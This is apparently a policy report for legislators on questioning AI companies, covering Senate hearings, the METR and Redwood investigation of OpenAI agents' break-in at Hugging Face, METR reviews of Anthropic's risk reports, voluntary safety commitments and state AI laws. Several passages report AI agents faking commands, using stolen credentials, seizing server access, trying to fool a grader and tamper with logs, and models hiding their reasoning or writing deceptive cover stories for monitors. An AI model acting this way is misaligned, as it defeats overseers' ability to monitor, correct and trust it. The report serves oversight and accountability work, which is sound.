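Most of Painter's evidence had been public since August, so senators gained more from questioning the experts. Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, asked Hobbhahn how far AI systems were from communicating in a form that people could no longer clearly interpret. "Minus 12 months," Hobbhahn replied. He said a year earlier, researchers studying an OpenAI model had seen reasoning that was partly not in English and that they couldn't fully understand.

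This matters because developers monitor models largely by reading the reasoning that models write out before acting. Hobbhahn said that nobody had a reliable technical solution, and that training other models to translate would be "very brittle". The Hugging Face records partly support him. The investigators could follow most of what the agents wrote, but admitted they didn't know what an agent meant by phrases such as "binding the forge".

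LaCasse reports in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability* that Hobbhahn asked Congress to consider requiring "embedded evaluations", in which independent researchers get the same access as employees throughout a model's development. Apollo would be an obvious candidate to do that work, so Hobbhahn has an interest in the proposal, though a sincere evaluator would also ask for this access after years of testing models from outside.

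Kokotajlo told senators that he had resigned from OpenAI partly because he had lost confidence that it would behave responsibly. He guessed there was about a 50% chance that AI would be doing the companies' whole research process by the end of 2028. He quoted Dan Selsam, an OpenAI researcher, who had written that he "barely" looks at raw code any more and struggles to engage deeply with the models' explanations. Quoting Selsam was a clever use of an outside witness's testimony, because Selsam still worked on OpenAI's models and the committee had nobody from the company to ask.

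Kokotajlo also wanted to redirect computing power away from automating AI research. He cited estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic each used about half of their computing power for AI research and development, and suggested 10% as an example of a lower share. The companies know the real percentages and could tell a committee. In his written testimony, he recommended making companies disclose this percentage and their incident logs to a third party.

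Ohm testified about who should pay when AI agents cause harm. Hawley's answer was, "if you break it, you pay for it." Ohm thought that people harmed by an agent might already be able to sue for negligence or over a defective product, but that it would take "a lot of confusing case law" to find out. Criminal law is harder to apply because it usually requires proof that a person intended the crime. Ohm suggested letting people sue developers under the federal computer crime law when an agent carries out a cyberattack. For deaths and serious injuries, he proposed strict liability, under which developers would pay even if they had taken reasonable care.

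Gaudette was less dramatic than the others. He said AI was making attacks on industrial systems faster and easier, but not necessarily creating new ways to attack them. In Monterrey, Mexico, an AI system had pointed an attacker towards the network that ran a water utility's equipment and tried thousands of password combinations. The attack failed because the utility had changed its default passwords. A panel of only AI researchers might not have mentioned such a simple defence.

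### Senators disagree about China

Gary Peters, a Michigan Democrat, said policymakers were "between a rock and a hard place", because slowing down would put the United States at a disadvantage if China set no similar limits. Joni Ernst, an Iowa Republican, wanted stronger safeguards without a pause. "If we pause, we're not going to see China pause," she said. Gallego doubted that China's government, which so severely restricts the internet and social media, would let rogue agents "go crazy" in its economy.

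All three were predicting Chinese policy, and none of the witnesses testified as an expert on it. Gallego and Ernst may not have been contradicting each other, because Beijing could keep tight control over the agents people in China use and still push its developers to build stronger models as fast as possible.

Kokotajlo thought slowing American research would also slow China's progress, presumably because Chinese developers learn from American models. If he is right, Ernst's objection is much weaker. To find out, a committee would have to ask an expert on Chinese developers how much those developers depend on American work, and no one on Hawley's panel could answer that.

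### The insiders of September 2024

On 17 September 2024, a Senate Judiciary subcommittee chaired by Richard Blumenthal held a hearing focused on testimony from people who had left AI companies. The witnesses were Helen Toner, who had been on the OpenAI board that dismissed Altman in November 2023; William Saunders, a former OpenAI researcher; Margaret Mitchell, who had worked at Google; and David Evan Harris, who had worked at Meta.

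Saunders told senators that, for long periods, security weaknesses at OpenAI would have let him or hundreds of other engineers bypass the company's access controls and steal its most advanced models, including GPT-4. An outside tester would have been very unlikely to discover this. Because the claim was about specific systems at a specific company, OpenAI's security records could confirm or refute it.

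Saunders spoke with less authority about OpenAI's o1 model, which he called the first to show steps towards a biological weapons risk. He had left the company in February, and it released o1 five days before the hearing. OpenAI had already said in its safety report on o1 that the model could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat.

An insider's knowledge goes out of date quickly. By September 2026, Kokotajlo had been away from OpenAI for more than two years, and his testimony was mostly forecasts and published evidence. The METR and Redwood investigators were outsiders, but they had read some of OpenAI's internal records that summer. The three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in 2026 could probably tell a committee more about the company's recent tests than either Kokotajlo or the investigators could.

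### The terms of the METR and Redwood investigation

METR and Redwood published the conditions of their investigation into the Hugging Face incident, and these are nearly as informative as their findings. OpenAI first gave the three investigators two days on its premises at the end of July, then invited them back for two more days on 5 August and another two on 15 August.

On the first visit, the investigators worked with about 80 transcripts, each a record of one agent's actions and reasoning, and then got about 200 more. OpenAI later estimated that these covered only about 30% of the relevant activity. On the third visit, the investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, covering more than 90% of the activity on the agents' message board, and only then learned that agents had successfully faked some of their commands. They would have missed this if OpenAI had kept to the original two days.

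The agreed period ran from 26 June to 13 July, but the investigators saw only one transcript from before 7 July. Blumenthal's complaint that OpenAI had provided data on a single week was therefore more accurate than the official dates suggest.

OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions, such as which models had taken part, how the agents had reasoned and whether they had hidden their actions. Pacifici also notes that the investigation did not cover whether the behaviour was part of a broader pattern, how it had arisen in training, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. It also excluded OpenAI's own response and a later intrusion into OpenAI's systems, in which agents gained administrator rights over a group of its servers.

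Kokotajlo compared this to investigating one worker's death at Jurassic Park while the owners forbid any questions about the other dinosaurs that got out. The comparison describes the scope fairly, but he didn't mention that OpenAI had given the investigators three times as long as it first planned.

The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports what METR has said a thorough investigation would need. The table compares those requirements with what OpenAI provided.

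| What METR says investigators need | What they had at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| The ability to run every model involved and reproduce its behaviour | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the research model that accounted for about 95% of the agents |
| Complete transcripts or test environments | About 1,300 transcripts, most of them missing a little activity |
| Interviews with staff | Conversations in some depth with nine researchers |
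| Searches of the training data for similar incidents | None; training was out of scope |
| Ideally, experiments that remove parts of the training data | None |

OpenAI could also redact any non-public information from the report. It limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to 30 snippets, so the investigators paraphrased others. It also removed details about how the research model was trained and used. The investigators said they noted in the text any other removal that was important to their conclusions. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

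The investigators needed that access because the transcripts were too long for people to read in six days. They gave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, although about 5% of the agents in the attack had run on the same model. It made mistakes and often uncritically adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was studying. In one case, it did not make clear that an agent's use of stolen credentials was malicious. The investigators checked what they could, but they could not rule out that the model had misled them.

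They also acknowledged that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in after the next incident, and that this concern had affected their judgment calls during drafting and editing. They still stood by their conclusions.

### How independent was it?

Readers criticised these terms in comments on the version of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* posted on the forum LessWrong. One wrote that it "cannot be called an independent report in any sense", because OpenAI could redact the text and refuse access next time. The same reader praised the investigators and wanted OpenAI to allow the kind of access that the US National Transportation Safety Board gets after an air crash. Another replied that OpenAI had at least let the investigators return twice when their first data proved inadequate.

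OpenAI doesn't seem to have answered these critics directly, though the investigators reported some of its reasons. It made many of the redactions to protect intellectual property. It said assembling all the data the investigators had asked for in early August would take much more time. It also said it had deactivated and encrypted the research model, so its own researchers couldn't use it either.

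Those explanations are reasonable for some of the gaps in the data, but they don't explain why the investigators couldn't ask whether similar incidents had happened before. That was also one of the questions Greg Casar asked in his August letter without getting an answer.

Even so, the investigation revealed more than the company's own account did. In *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) writes that OpenAI's technical report had disappointed him because it mostly confirmed what people already knew, but that he was astonished by what METR and Redwood added. A committee should use a report like this one and begin its own questioning with the subjects listed as excluded.

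*Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* (Stan, 2026) reports that Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, was due to brief senators privately on 16 September with the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Max Tegmark, and with nobody from the companies. The article calls her an independent researcher, but she works for METR, which depends on AI companies for access, and senators should have known that when they listened to her.

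### METR's reviews of Anthropic

Anthropic found one of its own incidents because it was preparing to show its records to outsiders. In July 2026, it announced three break-ins by its models. In August, while collecting transcripts for METR, its staff found a set that their first search had missed. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that these transcripts contained a fourth break-in, from January, by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

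The original count of three was wrong, though it may have been given in good faith. When an executive gives an incident count, members should therefore ask how the company searched for incidents and what it didn't search.

In October, METR published a review of Anthropic's claim that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models (those that pursue goals their developers did not intend) was low. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied solely on the company's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it, but made no redactions.

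The outside reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk was low, but mainly because its models weren't yet capable enough to cause such harm. They gave much less credit to its safeguards and training. They called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. An executive could truthfully tell a committee that outside reviewers agreed the risk was low, but omit these reasons for concern about the next model.

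The internal version also contained examples that Anthropic withheld from the public one, its *Risk Report* (2026). These examples led the reviewers to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. People who read only the public version would therefore have formed too favourable a view, and they still can't see the examples. Anthropic may have had good reasons for withholding them, since describing how a model got past its monitors could help someone else do it. But it has already shown them to METR, so a committee could also ask to see them in confidence.

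Anthropic has since given METR much more access. On 15 October, it announced that six METR staff could use its internal tools and systems almost as freely as its own risk assessment team, and that Anthropic could not veto their risk analysis, according to *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026).

A second review, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), followed in November and examined the risk that AI could speed up AI research. Anthropic shared extensive non-public data for the review. Anthropic could redact non-public information, but METR could disclose any redactions and say whether the missing information mattered to the findings. METR again agreed that catastrophic risk had been low in July. It also thought it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

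Some critics think that no amount of access would make METR a real check. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR has too few staff, no authority that Anthropic can't revoke, and close personal ties to the people it is supposed to check. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges says an accountant with such ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit.

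The personal ties are a fair concern, but METR's record suggests they haven't stopped it from criticising Anthropic. METR's earlier *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the company's February 2026 report did not adequately support its own conclusion. The lack of authority is harder to answer. Dario Amodei has compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but bank supervisors have legal powers and the bank can't ask them to leave. Congress could give AI evaluators similar protection by law.

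Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, writes in a personal capacity that there are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful AI systems might try to undermine human control. Companies report scores on alignment tests, but training may have taught the models only to do well on those tests. Even with better access, an evaluator could confirm a company's test results and still not know whether the model is safe. Committees should therefore ask outside witnesses which of their conclusions are measurements and which are judgments.

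### What employees say about unreleased models

Some of the most worrying evidence about AI companies has come from anonymous sources. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) reports that more than two dozen sources told Axios about debates inside the two companies. They said many employees no longer believed their companies' strongest internal models could be safely released.

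The sources said the models had been difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests. The most advanced ones had sometimes hidden their reasoning entirely or written a deceptive "cover story" to satisfy the people monitoring them. Some insiders thought the problems could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Staff were also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use.

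No executive appears to have told a legislature any of this in public. Altman last testified publicly to Congress in May 2025, long before these models existed. OpenAI told Axios that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that it had delayed part of a recent model's training to improve security. In the replies as Mills reports them, neither company denied that the models had been hard to control.

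The article is limited as evidence because it doesn't give the number of worried employees or any test results, and because employees who are frightened of a model have more reason to talk to a reporter than colleagues who aren't. But Mills notes that Anthropic's alignment lead also expressed concern in September, writing under his own name that development was "quickly becoming too fast for us to keep safe".

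A committee could turn these accounts into questions that an executive can answer and others can check. It could ask how many models the company has trained and then decided not to release, and when it made each decision. It could also ask in how many internal tests a model hid its reasoning or escaped its test environment. Staff could first interview some of the employees in private, so that members know which tests to ask about by name.

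## Recording promises and checking whether they were kept

Outside witnesses can help a committee check a company's claims about its current models, but promises can only be checked later, often after the members who heard them have turned to other subjects. Since 2023, AI companies have usually kept promises that named a product or document and a date. It has been very hard to tell whether they kept vaguer promises, and they have rewritten some of the most important ones.

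### What to write down

Staff can start a list of promises from the transcript and add to it when the written answers arrive. Each entry needs the exact words, the person who said them, the deadline and what would count as keeping the promise. If the witness gave no deadline, the committee can ask for one in its questions for the record.

| Exact words | Who made the promise | Deadline | What would count | Result |
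|---|---|---|---|---|
| "we are going to release an open source model ... this summer" | Sam Altman to Senator Ted Budd, May 2025 | September 2025 | A model that anyone can download and change | Kept in August 2025 |
| "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" | OpenAI, in an announcement, July 2023 | July 2027 | Records of computing power used for safety research | Disputed |
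| "Microsoft will work with you" | Brad Smith to Senator Maria Cantwell, in writing, May 2025 | None | Almost anything | Nobody could show that Microsoft broke it |

Altman's promise to Budd was to act, and OpenAI met the deadline by releasing two downloadable models on 5 August 2025. Strictly speaking, they were "open-weight" models, because OpenAI published the finished models but not the training data. Altman had also said that OpenAI believed the model would be the leading one, but that is an opinion and doesn't belong on the list.

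Support for a law is different, because the company doesn't control whether the law passes and can change its mind, as Altman did about licensing. At the same hearing, Senator Amy Klobuchar described her bill on risky uses of AI and asked Altman whether a "risk-based approach" was best. "That makes a lot of sense to me," he said. Altman had endorsed only a general idea, but a staff member might record his answer as support for the bill. The list should include the bill's number and whether the company supports the text as written.

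A promise to "work with" a committee is the weakest kind. When Cantwell asked whether Microsoft would work with her on a federal privacy law, it said yes and added that it had advocated such a law since 2005. Congress had not passed one in those 20 years. That was hardly Microsoft's fault, but it shows how long a company can keep this kind of promise without a law resulting. Cantwell could have asked Microsoft to send comments on her draft by a certain date and to let her publish them.

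### What written answers added in May 2025

After the May 2025 hearing, the Senate Commerce Committee gave senators a week to send questions and witnesses two more weeks to answer. The companies' answers sometimes supplied numbers and names missing from their oral testimony. The answers varied, as four questions about safety show.

Roger Wicker cited Altman's expectation that AI would become superhumanly persuasive well before it was superhumanly intelligent, and asked what OpenAI was doing to prevent that and whether the government should ban it. OpenAI replied that its tools enabled "the freedom to learn, the freedom to create, and the freedom to innovate", and that it designed its models not to have an agenda. The reply didn't mention superhuman persuasion.

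Wicker's question also included a complaint about left-wing bias, which gave OpenAI something else to answer. But three weeks before the hearing, OpenAI had made a change relevant to his question: it had removed persuasion from the dangers it tracks under its safety framework, and said it would address persuasion through its usage rules and other policies. OpenAI may have had good reasons for the change, and Wicker had given it a chance to explain them.

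**False statements by models.** Altman told Klobuchar at the hearing that hallucinations were "getting much better". Ed Markey later asked OpenAI and Microsoft in writing what they were doing about them. OpenAI's whole answer was, "We have usage policies that are designed to protect against potential harms." This was worse than Altman's oral answer, because usage policies govern what customers may do with a model and don't stop it from making things up.

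Microsoft answered the same question with several paragraphs and some figures. It said that changes to Copilot Studio, a tool for building chatbots, had raised citation accuracy from 85% to 90%. The figures cover one product and come from Microsoft's own tests, which the company didn't describe in enough detail for anyone to repeat. Still, Markey could ask for the same measurement a year later and show OpenAI that a competitor had managed to answer.

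**Testing before release.** Brian Schatz asked whether OpenAI's board was responsible for ensuring models were thoroughly tested. OpenAI replied in writing, without saying yes, that the board's Safety and Security Committee heard from company leaders about safety evaluations and oversaw major releases. It also named the US AI Safety Institute, a government body, as a testing partner. At the hearing, Altman had told John Hickenlooper that external testers were critical but had not named any. The written answer therefore gave senators two bodies they could question and a set of minutes they could request.

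Schatz asked whether OpenAI maintained the voluntary commitments it had made to the Biden White House. The company replied that it "continues to prioritize the safe, secure, and transparent development and use of AI technology". He then asked about the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which companies made at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. OpenAI said it "remains committed to fulfilling" them and linked to a February 2025 progress report.

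The second answer shows that OpenAI could write a plain yes when it wanted to. The company avoided confirming the White House commitments, which came from a president whose successor had rejected much of his AI policy, though it may have had no intention of dropping them. As far as the printed record shows, nobody had asked Altman about either set of commitments at the hearing, so Schatz learned something from the difference between the two answers.

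Schatz also asked whether OpenAI would commit to regular public disclosures about its operations and decisions. OpenAI answered that it had "a long track record of transparency". A committee should record that the company made no promise, because the answer describes the past. Staff can write back within days, while the company's lawyers are still working on the matter, and ask for a yes or no.

### The White House commitments of 2023

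In July 2023, seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Nine more had signed by July 2024. The commitments included testing models for dangerous abilities, protecting model weights (the files that make up a trained model), sharing information about risks and publishing reports on what their models could do.

Nobody set up a way to check whether the companies kept their commitments, so Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) did the checking themselves in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* They split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company had outsiders attack its models to find weaknesses. Two researchers separately scored all 16 companies on each indicator, using documents the companies had published by the end of 2024. They agreed on about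 three-quarters of the 480 scores and settled the rest by discussion with their co-authors.

| Company | Share of indicators met |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% |
| Anthropic | 80% |
| Google | 77% |
| Microsoft | 73% |
| Amazon and Meta | 67% each |
| Nvidia | 50% |
| Apple | 13% |
| Average of all 16 | 53% |

The companies did worst at showing that they protected model weights, and 11 of the 16 scored zero. The paper gives the average for this commitment as 17% in one place and 22.9% in another. The higher figure can't be right, because none of the other five companies met more than two of the three indicators, so the average couldn't have been above 21%.

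The score measures how much evidence a company has published, so an executive who quotes OpenAI's 83% to a committee has not shown that the company keeps its word. A company that guards its weights well but publishes nothing about it scores zero, even if it has a good security reason for staying silent, while one that publishes an excellent policy and ignores it can score full marks. The researchers chose not to use leaks, press reports or outside tests, which would have caught some of those cases.

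Some points were also easy to get. Fourteen companies scored 100% on labelling AI-generated sound and images, many because they don't make models that produce either. Meta got a point for protecting children because it works with two child-safety groups, although encryption on its platforms makes child exploitation harder to detect. The researchers said the commitments were so vague that they gave credit for helpful steps even where a company's other behaviour contradicted those steps.

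The most useful result for legislators may be the one on sharing information with government. Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned that point, by signing agreements that let the US AI Safety Institute test their models. Wang and colleagues did not count executives' testimony to Congress, which seems right because a few hours of questions are a poor substitute for access to a model.

In 2024, *MIT Technology Review* asked the first seven companies what they had done, and six replied. They described more progress on testing and labelling than on sharing information. In the companies' defence, they never promised to publish proof of most of these things. Wang and colleagues want future commitments to include that promise, for instance by requiring a report after six months.

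A committee could have spotted two other weaknesses in the commitments at the time. The first version covered only models more powerful than any then available, so it left out every product people were using. The companies also promised to follow the commitments only until regulations on the same issues came into force. A company could now argue that state laws have replaced parts of them. Members should ask each company which parts it still considers binding.

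### OpenAI's pledge of computing power

In July 2023, OpenAI announced a "Superalignment" team to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. It promised to devote 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to this work over the next four years. Safety researchers need a lot of computing power to run experiments on large models, so this was a serious and specific promise.

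The company disbanded the team the following May. In *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, Kahn (2024) reported that half a dozen people familiar with the team's work said it had never received anything close to that amount. Managers had repeatedly turned down its requests for extra chips. Jan Leike, who had led the team with Ilya Sutskever, wrote after resigning that it had sometimes been "struggling for compute". OpenAI didn't respond to Kahn's request for comment.

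One of the sources said nobody had explained how to calculate the 20%. It could have meant 5% a year, or 1 or 2% for three years and the rest in the fourth. Under the last reading, OpenAI could give the team very little in 2024 and still keep its promise in 2027.

Senator Schatz and four other senators wrote to Altman in July 2024. Their letter, published by Schatz's office (2024), began by asking whether OpenAI would honour its commitment "to dedicate 20 percent of its computing resources to research on AI safety". OpenAI had made a much smaller promise in July 2023, which covered 20% of the computing power it had "secured to date". AI companies have been buying chips very quickly. If OpenAI had ten times as much computing power in 2027 as in July 2023, the original pledge would come to 2% of it.

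OpenAI replied on 31 July, two weeks before the deadline. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, said that the company would uphold the promise "over multiple years", according to BNN Bloomberg (2024), which described the promise as 20% of OpenAI's computing resources. The letter accurately referred to the resources OpenAI "had secured", but a reader who didn't know the original wording could easily miss that the promise covered only those resources, which OpenAI could have made clear with one more sentence.

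The next day, Altman posted an update on social media that described the 20% as going to safety efforts "across the entire company", as NDTV (2024) reported. In 2023, the money and chips were for one very hard research problem. If the new version includes everything that OpenAI calls safety, such as filters that stop ChatGPT from giving offensive answers, it is far easier to meet. There is a decent argument for the change, because Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had said after Leike left that they wanted to put more emphasis on testing real models. But Altman presented the new version as the original promise, introducing it with the words "as we said last july".

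The senators also made an easily avoided mistake by asking OpenAI for the actual percentage only if it did not plan to honour the pledge. OpenAI said it planned to honour it, so it had no need to give a figure, and it doesn't appear to have given one.

According to Tech Brew's summary, the *New Yorker* reported in April 2026 that the team had received only about 1 to 2%, on the oldest hardware. This fits what Kahn's sources said. It doesn't quite prove that OpenAI broke its promise, because the reported figure is a share of everything the company had in 2024, while the promise was for a share of what it had secured by July 2023, and the four years aren't over.

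The period covered by OpenAI's pledge ends in July 2027, six months into the new Congress. To check whether OpenAI is keeping the pledge, a committee could write to the company now and ask how much computing power it had secured when it made the pledge, how much it has used for safety research each year since, and which projects it counted as safety research.

The same 2024 letter got a better result with another request, in which the senators asked OpenAI to let government agencies test its next major model before release. Altman said the company was working on this. That autumn, the American and British safety institutes tested OpenAI's o1 model before the full version came out, and they published their results in December. The senators had asked one company to do one specific thing before a release, and the agencies could confirm that it had happened.

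### The safeguards missing from GPT-5.3-Codex

On 5 February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. Fortune (2026) reported that day that Altman called it "our first model that hits 'high' for cybersecurity on our preparedness framework". Under this framework, which sets out OpenAI's safety rules, a "high" rating requires the company to have certain safeguards in place. OpenAI wrote in the model's safety report that it was applying the rating as a precaution, because it had no definitive evidence that the model was this capable but couldn't rule it out.

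OpenAI listed its safeguards, including automated monitoring and limits on who could use the most advanced features. These mostly protect against people who want to misuse the model. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, said the framework also required safeguards against the model itself acting deceptively, sabotaging safety research or hiding what it could do. It accused OpenAI of releasing the model without them and so of breaking California's new AI safety law, according to Fortune (2026).

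OpenAI said the Midas Project had misread the framework, though it admitted that the wording was "ambiguous". OpenAI had explained in the safety report that the extra safeguards were necessary only for a model that combined high hacking ability with long-range autonomy, meaning it could work alone for long periods. The company had judged from indirect tests that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked that autonomy.

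That may well be what OpenAI meant when it wrote the framework. A model that can't do much without a person has fewer chances to cause trouble by itself. But OpenAI published the explanation on the day of the release, when a stricter reading of the rule would have delayed a product. It could have corrected the framework beforehand. It was also less cautious about autonomy than about hacking, since it gave the model a high rating when it was unsure of the model's hacking ability but didn't apply the extra safeguards when it was unsure of the model's autonomy.

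The question came up again after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. In July, Fortune (2026) reported that some experts doubted whether OpenAI had properly implemented the same kind of safeguards for models used on a large scale inside the company. The July incident involved different models, so it doesn't show who was right in February. But the February argument is now much harder to use again, because agents that coordinate an attack over several days can clearly work for long periods without help.

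California doesn't appear to have announced any penalty over GPT-5.3-Codex. A committee that wants to avoid this kind of dispute can ask a company, before its next major release, to list every safeguard its framework requires for that model and the date each one started working. The company then has to interpret any ambiguous rule before it knows which reading will be convenient.

### How companies have rewritten their frameworks

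A company that can't keep a promise in its framework can also change the framework, as Anthropic did in May 2025. Its Responsible Scaling Policy required strong security against theft of its more dangerous models. Shortly before first applying those rules to a model, Claude Opus 4, Anthropic narrowed them so that they no longer covered theft by some employees who already had access to the systems holding the model weights. Outside researchers complained about the timing.

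Anthropic made a bigger change in February 2026. The original 2023 policy had committed the company to pause training if its models became more capable than its safety measures could handle. The new version dropped that commitment in its old form. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *Time* that stopping while competitors carried on wouldn't help anyone. Anthropic now says it would consider delaying if it were leading the race and thought the risk of catastrophe was significant.

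Kaplan makes a serious argument that if Anthropic paused alone, less careful companies might take the lead and the world could end up no safer. But Anthropic already knew about its competitors in 2023, when it made the promise and got credit for it. The new policy instead requires regular reports on the risks of the company's models, and METR has since reviewed and criticised some of these reports. Outsiders have learned more from them than from the old promise, though the reports can't stop a training run.

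Google DeepMind has mostly added to its Frontier Safety Framework. In February 2025, it added recommended security levels and an approach to models that might deceive their developers. That September, it extended its safety reviews to some models used only inside the company. It also added harmful manipulation to the dangers it tracks, five months after OpenAI dropped persuasion from its own list. However, Google also said in the February version that whether it followed the framework might depend on other companies adopting similar rules. OpenAI's April 2025 framework similarly allows it to relax its requirements if a competitor releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards.

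Google has also faced a complaint about a promise it hadn't changed. In March 2025, it released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public without the safety report it had committed to publish with major models. Google said the release was experimental, and published a short report about three weeks later.

With conditions like these, a framework describes more accurately what a company will do under pressure, but it is less useful to anyone relying on it. If every company may relax its rules when another does, one careless developer could lead all the others to relax theirs. Members should therefore ask executives which safeguards they would keep regardless of what competitors do. They should also save a copy of each framework on the day of a hearing, because the version on the company's website may change within a year.

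### What changes when a promise becomes law

Three states have turned parts of these promises into legal duties. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies its strictest rules to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train the largest models. These companies must publish and follow a safety framework. If they make an important change to it, they must publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days. Under this law, Anthropic could still have dropped its promise to pause, but it would have had to disclose the change.

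The companies must also publish a report when they release a new frontier model. They must tell California's Office of Emergency Services about a critical safety incident within 15 days, or tell the authorities within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. They must also regularly send the office a summary of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally. They may black out secrets in the documents they publish, but they must give a reason and keep the full version for five years.

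SB 53 bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and about whether a company is following its framework, except for statements made in good faith that were reasonable at the time. The ban isn't limited to official filings. If a company wrote to minority members of Congress and falsely claimed that it had followed its framework, it could be breaking California law, even though the lie is probably not a federal crime.

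Only the state's attorney general can enforce these rules, and the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. That is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company that takes in $500 million a year, and a far smaller share for the largest developers. The fine alone is unlikely to change a decision about a major release, but an official finding that the company had misled the public might.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and applies to companies of the same size. It will require them to publish frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). When Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025, her office said the attorney general could sue over missing reports and false statements, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. The law also creates an office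 in the state's financial regulator to oversee the companies.

Illinois has gone further on checking with SB 315, which also takes effect at the start of 2027 and requires large developers to have an independent audit every year from 2028. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), calls it the first state law to do so. An audit required by law should be harder for a company to cancel than an invitation to METR. How well the audits work will depend largely on who chooses and pays the auditors, and on whether they can see internal models and logs.

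These laws could also encourage vaguer promises, because an attorney general can enforce a precise framework more easily than a promise of "appropriate" safeguards. OpenAI's dispute with the Midas Project was about an ambiguous sentence, and other companies' lawyers will have noticed that the ambiguity helped OpenAI. The best protection is for auditors and legislators to object to vague wording when a company publishes its framework, before anyone needs to rely on it.

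### What a committee can ask for now

In 2023, senators could ask a company for its safety policy, but it might not have had one. Any large developer must now have several documents that a committee can request by name:

- the version of the framework that was in force on a particular date, and the published reasons for each change since
- the full text of anything the company blacked out
- its summaries of the risks from models used internally
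- any incident report it has filed with a state, with the date of the filing
- from 2028, the Illinois audits

The state laws don't oblige a company to give Congress anything it hasn't published, so a committee may still need a subpoena. But a company can't deny having the documents these laws require without admitting that it broke the law. A committee can also ask California for incident reports, which the state may share with the federal government but the public can't get through a records request. From 2027, the state will publish a yearly summary without company names, which should at least show how common such incidents are.

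In August 2026, House Democrats asked OpenAI whether anyone had warned it before the break-in. SB 53 also helps answer this kind of question. It requires large developers to give employees who work on these risks a way to report dangers anonymously, and normally to tell their directors about the reports at least every three months. A committee can ask how many reports the directors received in the first half of 2026 and what they did about them, without asking for anyone's name.

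Because of gaps in California's law, a company could truthfully tell a committee that it had reported every incident the law required, even if it had reported none. Three of the law's four kinds of critical incident involve actual death, injury or catastrophic harm, and no one has reported any such harm from the Hugging Face break-in. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. OpenAI's agents did try to fool an automated grader and interfere with logs, but the company's lawyers could argue that this did not meet the definition.

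A better question would be whether OpenAI told California about the break-in, when it did so, and, if it didn't, why it decided it didn't have to. Congress may not have long to use the state laws this way, because some members and AI companies want a federal law that would override them. Such a law could keep the duty to report and extend it to any case in which a model breaks into someone else's computers.

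## How parliaments outside the US Congress question AI companies

Congress can order the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic to testify because they live in the United States. Other parliaments mostly have to rely on invitations, and companies usually send someone else. Some of these parliaments have still gotten useful answers, often because their members could keep asking about one point until the witness addressed it.

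### What each parliament can require

Committees of the British, Australian and Canadian parliaments can summon witnesses and demand documents, but they can't enforce a summons against a foreigner abroad. The European Parliament's committees can't compel private companies to testify or hand over documents.

| Committee of the | Can it compel a foreign executive? | Is evidence sworn? | How long may one member press a witness? | Does it publish written evidence? |
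|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK House of Commons | Only if the executive is in the UK | Rarely, though a committee can require an oath | No fixed limit; the chair decides | Usually |
| Australian Senate | Only if the executive is in Australia | Sometimes | No fixed limit; the chair shares out the time | Usually, including answers sent after a hearing |
| Canadian House of Commons | Only if the executive is in Canada | Rarely, though a committee can require an oath | Usually about six minutes in the first round, then less | Usually, in English and French |
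| European Parliament | No | No | Usually a minute or two, and chairs often group the questions | Sometimes |

In the first three, lying to a committee is contempt of parliament even without an oath, but the penalties are weak. The UK House of Commons last fined anyone in 1666. Under a 1987 law, the Australian parliament can jail a person for up to six months or fine a company up to A$25,000. The European Parliament can withdraw a company's lobbying passes, as it did to Amazon in 2024 after the company declined to attend a hearing on working conditions.

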